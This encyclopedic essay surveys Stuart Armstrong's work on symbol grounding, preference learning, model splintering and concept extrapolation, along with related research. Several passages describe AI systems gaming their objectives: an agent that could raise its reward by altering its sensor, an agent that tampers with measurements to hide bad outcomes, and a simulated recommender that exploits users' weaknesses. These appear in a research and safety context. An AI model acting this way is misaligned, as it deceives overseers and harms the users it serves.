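Armstrong also proposed testing whether GPT-3 or a successor could produce special and general relativity if given all the physics papers up to 1904, perhaps without those of Hendrik Lorentz, who came close to special relativity. He would be "extremely surprised, and mildly terrified" if it succeeded, because he thought this would require a grounded understanding of physics.

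### Tricking GPT-3

Armstrong later tested GPT-3 with prompts meant to expose its lack of grounding. One was a numbered list of rules for completing a text. The rules banned lists and numerals, and required sentences of at least twenty words, every third one in another language, and a signature on the ninth. The list broke several of these rules, and ended partway through item 11 with the words "The problems began when I started to". In one trial GPT-3 continued with facts about a children's novel, in mostly short English sentences full of numerals. Armstrong concluded that GPT-3 had treated the instructions as text to copy, and that most humans would have understood them easily.

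Commenters disagreed, arguing that the prompt ended before the list was finished, so the best guess at what follows item 11 is item 12. One of them compared GPT-3 to a person behind one-way glass who watches someone type and gets an electric shock for every wrong guess at the next key. A person in that position would probably get a lot of shocks if they began to obey the rules.

*More GPT-3 and symbol grounding*, which Armstrong based on work with Rebecca Gorman and Oliver Daniel-Koch, has a simpler example. The prompt had six lines, each beginning with the statement that a woman died on Friday the 5th. The first five lines added that she went to work at the office on Monday the 1st, Tuesday the 2nd, and so on up to Friday. The last line stopped after "On Saturday the 6th". GPT-3 wrote that she went to work again, with a probability of over 99.7%. Yet when Armstrong asked whether people who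 die can go to work at the office, GPT-3 answered that there was no evidence that they do.

He then deleted every mention of the death except the first:

| How GPT-3 completed the Saturday line | Probability |
|---|---|
| She went to work at the office | 43% |
| She was found dead | 34% |
| She died | 11% |
| She stayed at home, stayed in bed or did not go to work | 11% |

Armstrong saw three patterns competing here: repetition of the earlier lines, the consequences of death, and the habit of not working at weekends. He concluded that GPT-3 had some understanding of what words mean, but not a lot.

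One reader replied that such a repetitive text looks like a poem or a joke. That reader would have given the dead woman a 30% to 50% chance of going to work. Another suggested moving the death to Sunday the 7th, to see whether "found dead" became less likely for the Saturday. This would have been a better experiment than the original, because it would have changed the facts while leaving the wording almost the same.

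Armstrong described one test that doesn't depend on odd wording. It uses a diary that mentions the weather in London each day. One program continues the diary from patterns in the text. Another predicts tomorrow's weather, then predicts what the diarist would write. Their continuations usually match, but they may differ when the diarist has just promised to leave on a two-day holiday, without the diary, if tomorrow is sunny. If the second program predicts sun, it should leave the next entry empty, while the first has no basis for doing so. Armstrong acknowledged that a program could also learn to do this from text if its training data included similar promises followed by empty entries.

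### How the forecast failed

AI has since passed the ceiling that Armstrong predicted. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he found while working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, open since 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct.

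According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Other results involved less human help. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) list the famous Navier–Stokes problem among those that AI agents have solved, and note that the people prompting the agents sometimes had no formal expertise in mathematics.

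In their own study, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations in physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with standard tools and 46 without web access. Several other apparent mistakes turned out to be errors in the experts' solutions. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the best agents now match world experts at such calculations, over a wider range of topics than any one person could cover. They also stress that the problems extend known techniques, and that autonomous agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

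Armstrong's first premise still looks sound, since nothing in these results suggests that language models simulate people from electrons upwards. The last step of his argument fails for mathematics, whatever one thinks about grounding. Prime numbers are not physical objects, and a program can use a proof checker to test whether an argument works without either having any contact with the world. A system could therefore find proofs that no human has found, even if it had no grounded symbol for a rabbit.

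The second premise no longer describes how companies train their models. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof or a working program whether or not a human could have written it, so imitating people is no longer enough. Leading models also learn from images and use tools. A defender of the forecast could fairly say that it concerned programs that only imitate text, and that nobody has tested it on such a program as large as today's best systems. But Armstrong had named reinforcement learning as a possible source of pressure toward the better model, and still thought it very unlikely that a program would develop it.

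The main mistake is in the third premise. Armstrong compares a simple model of text with a complete physical model of humanity, but there are many models in between. A program that learns to multiply gets better at predicting any text that contains multiplication, and it doesn't need physics for this. In reply to the GPT-3 trials, a commenter pointed out that GPT-3 had already learned some multiplication, and Armstrong agreed that this was a good example. Each partial model of this kind can improve prediction enough to be worth learning, so a program can improve a great deal without ever getting closer to M_p.

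Tools make it even easier to get from text to a model of the physical world. One of the 50 physics problems concerns air or water flowing over a flat plate. The expected solution is to write a program that solves the equations of fluid flow, then measure the result. GPT-6 Astra solved this problem. An agent that works this way can build a physical model for each problem instead of storing one internally.

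### What researchers find inside the models

Researchers can check whether training on text produces partial models of the world by using a probe, a small program that they train to read a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on games of Othello. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the rules or the board. Their probe still identified what was on each square of the board, with an error rate of 1.7%.

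A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the board, but the network may not use it, just as the guard absorbed in a novel did not notice the breaking window. Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity so that it represented a different board, and checked which moves it then predicted. The new predictions had an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, while the original predictions would have had 2.68. So the network was using its representation of the board, which it had developed without reinforcement learning or pictures.

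In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) gave the language model Llama 2 the names of tens of thousands of places and tried to predict each place's location from the model's internal activity. For the largest version of the model, the predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This is strong evidence that the model contains the information, but much weaker evidence about how the model uses it.

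Armstrong's worry has proved correct in at least one case. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of many simulated planetary systems that followed Newton's laws, hoping that it would recover the law of gravitation. The model instead produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong, according to 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. These separate laws worked well enough that the model never learned the single law governing all the systems.

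### Relativity from old books

Researchers are now proposing tests like the 1904 test. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) suggest a general version, in which a committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough and the system gets a dataset of everything known before it and nothing from afterwards.

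The independent researcher Michael Hla has come closest to running Armstrong's test. Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, along with the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. According to 张, the model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

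This agrees with Armstrong's expectation but is weak evidence for it, because the model is so small. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* reports that it has 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about 22 billion tokens, or pieces of words. GPT-3 had about fifty times as many parameters and could not do research physics, even though its training text included modern physics. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) collected 54 billion tokens for a model with 7.24 billion parameters. That model's training text ends after special relativity and before general relativity, so it could be used for half of the test.

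Clean data is also hard to get. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text dated before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because old documents often carry the wrong date. A success in the 1904 test would therefore need careful checking. A failure would also have more than one explanation, since a model might understand the physics of 1904 well and still be unable to devise a replacement.

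Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, defends a more modest version of Armstrong's view. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but argues that it can't leap from experience to the assumptions themselves. Zahavy proposes sensory grounding through models that simulate the physical world. The Riemann proof isn't evidence against this position, because proving a theorem means deriving consequences from given assumptions, which Zahavy accepts a language model could plausibly do.

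### Harnad and Gubelmann on language models

Harnad still holds that text cannot supply direct grounding. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he argues that someone can learn a new word from a description only if enough of the words in the description are already connected to things through the senses and action. ChatGPT has no such words to start from. Harnad finds its abilities surprising, and tries to explain them by regularities that appear only in an enormous amount of text by people whose own words are grounded.

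Reto Gubelmann, in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024), replies that the symbol grounding problem does not apply to language models. He argues that it arises only for those who think meaning is a correspondence between symbols and things. If the meaning of a word lies in the norms for using it, there is no gap between symbol and world to bridge, and the question is whether a language model follows those norms.

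Armstrong's 2018 definition gives a different answer from both and conflicts with the verdict "almost certainly ungrounded". Under this definition, grounding depends only on how well an internal variable predicts the feature, regardless of whether the information came from a camera or from text. By this standard Llama 2 has fairly good symbols for the locations of places, but they work only in a limited range of situations. Its variable changes correctly as the conversation moves from Paris to Lima, but if a town moved to higher ground after the training data ended, the variable would still represent the old site until somebody told the model.

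## Reading human values and an AI's concepts from internal variables

Armstrong wanted an AI to learn human preferences, and he hoped to find the variables in human brains that represent them. An AI that learns this way has to interpret someone else's symbols, and he defined grounding for that situation in the second half of his 2020 post.

### One agent reading another

The 2018 definition compares an internal variable with a feature of the world. In 2020 Armstrong dropped the world from the definition, because a feature such as "human being" has no exact counterpart in physics, and people understand each other's use of the term without one. In the 2020 definition, each agent has a private history of inputs and outputs, h, and a grounding map, g, from that history to the agent's features.

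Agent B has no direct access to A's feature f_A, so it uses an estimate, f′_A. To find the probability that f′_A equals n, B considers the grounding maps, syntaxes and histories that A might have. It works out what probability A would give to n in each case, then averages the results, giving more weight to likelier cases. B counts f_A as perfectly grounded if B has a feature of its own, f_B, such that for every history h_B

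Q_B(f′_A = n | h_B, g_B) = Q_B(f_B = n | h_B, g_B)

Suppose both features are the number of people in a room. When A is in the room and B is outside, B should expect the number to be whatever A thinks it is, and the two sides match. When B is in the room counting three people and A is outside, B is certain of the number but not certain that A knows it, so the match fails. Armstrong therefore considers perfect grounding far too strong a condition. In practice B has to judge when to trust A, who might, for example, mistake a lifelike robot in poor light for a person.

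B can also misunderstand A while predicting the world correctly. If A feels fear and disgust together whenever A is cold, and only then, B can model the combination as a single feature, "cold", and use it to predict the temperature. By the definition, A's "cold" is well grounded, although A has no such feature. This is harmless if B only wants to know the temperature, but not if B wants to know what A feels. Armstrong adds that people mostly avoid such mismatches by talking, since a warning about a tiger is useless unless others understand it at once.

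The definition has another gap, which Armstrong does not discuss. It compares two separate probabilities but does not test whether the two features vary together. Suppose a fair coin lies in a box that B can never open, and A guesses which side is up. B assigns a probability of one half to the coin being heads and one half to A guessing heads. These probabilities match after every history, so B counts A's guess as perfectly grounded, even though it carries no information about the coin. If B could open the box, the match would fail as soon as B saw the coin. The definition therefore works only for facts that B could come to know. A simple repair would be to use B's probability that the two features agree.

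Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, made a different criticism in a comment on a related post. Holtman thought the two-agent definition described failures of translation, whereas the usual worry is that a learning agent's own symbols will stop corresponding to the world. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) addresses that worry by describing an agent that plans inside a learned model of the world. For every state and every action, the sensor readings in the model must match those that the real sensors would produce. A model that only stored past observations in a table would fail this test, even though it would fit those observations perfectly.

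Passing the test is not enough for safety. In Holtman's example, an agent gets its reward from a sensor that counts paperclips. It could increase its reward by making more paperclips, but also by altering the sensor or changing the number inside its own computer. Its reward is well grounded in the sensor signal and poorly grounded in paperclips, much as the door alarm was a better symbol for the circuit than for intruders. The 2018 definition covers this case. Holtman is right that the 2020 definition does not, since it takes B's grounding for granted. Reading a person's values, however, is a problem of translation.

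### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

It is hard for an AI to infer people's preferences from their behaviour alone, without examining their brains, because people make mistakes. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win but played badly, or may have wanted to lose and did so skilfully. In a 2018 paper, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot determine which pairing of values and biases a person has. They also proved that favouring simple explanations does not help, because an AI that does so will settle on a pairing that is simple but wrong.

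Three such pairings fit any behaviour whatever:

- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
- The person always does the opposite of what would serve their wishes, and wishes for the opposite of what they do.
- The person has no preferences and simply behaves that way.

All three are simpler than the truth, which has to describe real preferences and a long list of human biases. In March 2021 Armstrong gave a shorter version of the argument in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. Let R be a person's preferences, p the way they turn preferences into actions, and π the resulting behaviour. Since R and p together determine π,

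H(R,p) = H(π) + H(R,p|π)

The last term is the uncertainty about preferences and biases that remains for someone who knows everything the person would ever do. Unless this uncertainty is zero, the missing information has to come from something other than the person's behavior.

Armstrong illustrated this with a chocolate auction. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. The bidder values one kind at €40 and the other at €30. Before each sale the auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0, which moves the bid up or down by €10, and then describes the chocolate as sweet (milk) or sour (dark). The bids are:

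| Number mentioned | Milk, "sweet" | Dark, "sour" |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The obvious explanation is that the bidder prefers milk chocolate and has an anchoring bias, a tendency to bid closer to a number they have just heard. But someone who prefers dark chocolate would make the same bids if the word "sweet" added €10 and "sour" took €10 off, either through a bias or because the description really changes how much they enjoy the chocolate. That gives three explanations of the difference between the milk and dark chocolate bids. In each, the number may affect the bids through a bias or because the bidder really enjoys naming a figure close to it, so there are six explanations in total. If all six are equally likely, H(R,p|π) is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

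Armstrong argues that people can interpret further experiments, such as letting the bidder choose the number, only because they already assume a good deal about bidders, for example that they want money and may know about their own biases. He thinks these assumptions are true, but an AI does not get them from observation. Gorman and Armstrong later called them normative assumptions.

### Three levels of access

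Looking inside the brain helps less than one might hope. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent:

- Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in response to any input.
- White-box knowledge also covers the algorithm that produces this behaviour.
- Structured white-box knowledge adds labels that identify which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, preferences and so on.

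Simplicity is a good guide from the first level to the second, where it rules out algorithms with useless extra parts, but a poor one from the second to the third. Suppose an observer knows only that an agent should have beliefs and preferences that feed into a part that selects actions. The observer could label two wires "beliefs" and "preferences" and call everything else the action selector. This is simpler than the correct labelling because it doesn't require specifying where the real beliefs end and the real preferences begin.

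One reader of the post objected that preferences often simplify a description. For example, when hockey teams change ends, a single change to what each team is aiming at explains all the new movements. This is a good reason to expect an accurate model of people to contain something that works like a preference, but it doesn't tell an observer which part of the model that is. Another reader suggested that preferences might be something onlookers calculate from many parts of an agent, rather than a part of the agent. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, so a search for one "preference variable" in the brain may fail even with perfect data.

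Armstrong's remedy was to add more facts about preferences. They usually change more slowly than beliefs, so a single observation should affect them less, and one could try to measure that difference in bits. Sudden changes in preferences tend to come with personal crises, and a red face and shouting usually mean anger. Each such fact rules out some labellings. Armstrong didn't know whether a few would be enough, or whether beliefs, preferences and biases are too tangled to separate even with many examples.

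Grounding could make these facts much easier to supply. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that if an AI already understands human concepts, its designers might only need to point it to a collection of psychology research and tell it to treat the research as roughly true. An ungrounded AI could not use the research, because it would not know what "anger" or "regret" refers to. The instruction to believe psychologists is still a normative assumption, though a short one. When a commenter asked whether Armstrong himself could extract the right assumptions this way, Armstrong said no, but he expected to get closer than he would with other approaches.

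Grounding also makes an AI more powerful, whether or not it has the right goals. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a system that picks one video a day for each of 150 users and tries to get them to watch to the end. A system that started with no knowledge of a user initially succeeded less than 40% of the time. One that knew the user's preferences and weaknesses succeeded about 77% of the time, but left users worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always chose the video the user would most enjoy left them better off, but got them to finish only about 46% of the videos.

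To represent grounding, Gorman and Armstrong gave another system one true fact about the user each time the user rejected a video. It soon did almost as well as the system that had full information. Since they supplied the facts directly, the simulation shows how much such knowledge helps a manipulative system, but not how quickly a real one would acquire it.

### Finding a human concept inside an AI

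People face the reverse problem when they want to check what an AI is aiming at. They need to find which parts of the AI's model of the world correspond to the concepts people use, a task called ontology identification. Armstrong's 2018 definition offers a test for a proposed match. If someone suspects that a variable means "a diamond is in the vault", they can measure how well it predicts whether the diamond is there, including when a thief has replaced the camera feed.

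Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, treat grounding as an audit relative to a context, a type of meaning, a threat model and a reference distribution. The reference distribution supplies the frequencies that Armstrong's set E leaves out. Correlation is only one of their criteria. Another requires the mechanisms responsible for meaning to be inside the agent, and for the strongest claims the agent must have acquired them through learning or evolution.

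But someone still has to find the proposed matches before they can be tested. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, calls this the pointers problem. People care about things in their own models of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, most of which they never observe directly. An AI's model may have no matching variable, or may have one that no one has identified. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate faithfully into a strong AI's terms, but gives a roughly 10–20% chance that he is wrong.

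The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies how to get an AI to reveal what it knows. Its *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a small example. The game of life is a grid of cells that turn on and off under simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across it. Scientists see only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1% of timesteps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of timesteps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists guess that some object is travelling between the sensors and name it a "glider", without knowing what it looks like. They then train a model that predicts the readings well, and want to find the glider in it.

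Searching for the variable with the highest mutual information with the sensor readings would find the wrong one, because the model's own forecast of the two sensors predicts their readings at least as well as any glider does. The forecast would still predict the readings if something faked them. The scientists could test how well a variable tracks gliders only if they already had another way of spotting gliders. This is a version of Armstrong's warning against choosing variables by correlation.

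ARC proposes looking for the reason behind the correlation. In the model, the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, nothing gets in their way, and they pass A and then B. For any new pair of readings, the scientists can check whether those steps occurred. If they did not, something else caused the readings. But a glider can also form in an unusual way, for example when a "glider gun" fires it. The explanation from the training data includes how gliders usually form, so the method would flag this real glider as an anomaly. ARC suggests looking for the latest common cause of both readings, but is not sure this will work.

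### When a match breaks

Even a correct match may hold only in familiar situations. Armstrong calls it model splintering when an agent moves to a new model of the world and an old concept or goal becomes ambiguous. In one of his examples, temperature, modern physics defines the concept by the relation between energy and entropy, while psychology studies how hot a person feels. Both concepts come from the everyday idea of temperature, but they can differ.

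He also gave a formal account, using an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory sorts "rubes", which are smooth red cubes, from "bleggs", which are furry blue eggs. An AI that can see only colour gets one point for every red object. It then acquires a better model that also includes shape and texture. Any new reward that gives the same score as the old one in every old situation counts as a refactoring of it. Counting red objects, counting cubes, counting smooth objects and averaging the three all qualify. When a furry red cube arrives, counting red objects gives one point, counting smooth objects gives none, and the average gives two thirds. The reward has splintered because reasonable refactorings now give different scores.

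New detail does not always cause splintering. If some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple but are still smooth cubes, the AI can treat the new shade as red, and all the refactorings agree. Armstrong suggested that an AI look for disagreements among refactorings and become more cautious or ask a person when it finds them.

Holtman pointed out that this combines two different events. In the first, the classifier trained on black cats and white dogs faces an ambiguous case when someone shows it a white cat, even though its model has not changed. In the second, an AI creates the ambiguity itself by improving its model. Armstrong answered that the same remedies may work for both. Holtman agreed, but said that designers can prevent the two events in different ways, by controlling what the AI encounters in the first case and by changing how it learns in the second.

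### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later work at Aligned AI, a company he joined after Oxford, concerns concept extrapolation, his term for extending a concept after it splinters. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The simplest goal that fits is to produce more such videos. He argued that "make actual people happy" is a little less simple, but much easier to fit to the videos than a goal about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. A system that generates several candidate goals might therefore include the right one. Armstrong said he strongly believed that concept extrapolation could partly solve symbol grounding in this way, but had not proved it.

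Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested the approach on a simple video game in which an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" were the same goal. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward, and the company's method, ACE, produced two candidate goals. One version of the agent pursued the average of both. For another, a person looked at an image of success under each goal and chose the coin.

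| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The standard agent beat the simplest one by less than four percentage points, probably because it had learned to avoid obstacles. The standard agent would jump against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. The ACE agent went back for the coin. This behavior is better evidence than the scores that it had learned the intended goal. But it missed more than a quarter of the coins, and it had trained in the new levels while the standard agent had not. One game with two obvious candidate goals is also far from the general solution sought in the paper.

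In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), the method starts with labelled examples on which several concepts agree perfectly, and unlabelled examples on which they sometimes differ. ACE trains two classifiers that must both fit the labels. It then finds the unlabelled examples on which the classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree there more confidently. With the black cats and white dogs, one classifier could end up sorting by colour and the other by species.

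An earlier method, DivDis, pushes the mutual information between the two classifiers' predictions on the new examples towards zero. This is ideal when the new examples are an even mix of black and white cats and dogs, but it goes wrong if most cats are still black. ACE needs only a minimum estimate of how often the concepts disagree.

Daniels and colleagues also tried ACE on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land, with some exceptions in the training data. ACE identified the type of bird in 92.8% of test pictures and the background in 90.7%. Ordinary training achieved 84.7% for birds and 63.1% for backgrounds. On the hardest combination of bird and background, ACE was right about the bird 70.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for ordinary training.

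Their last experiment is closest to the problem of the diamond in the vault. An agent sometimes tampers with measurements to hide a bad outcome, and a detector has to tell real successes from fake ones. The concepts "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" agree throughout the trusted training data. Nobody has to choose between the two classifiers, because the agent in this test tampers only when the outcome is bad. Where the classifiers differ, the one that outputs "bad" should therefore be tracking the outcome. Without using any of the untrusted measurements, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method on one of two datasets and fell behind it on the other.

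The method depends on a good estimate of how often the concepts disagree. Daniels and colleagues can estimate this from the unlabelled data, but they used the true answers to help choose the cut-off for the estimate. The classifiers can also learn to disagree about something irrelevant while still fitting all the labels, a weakness that matters more for human values. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong said that most of the problem is solved once the right candidate is on the list, and that asking a person to choose is only a stopgap for present systems.
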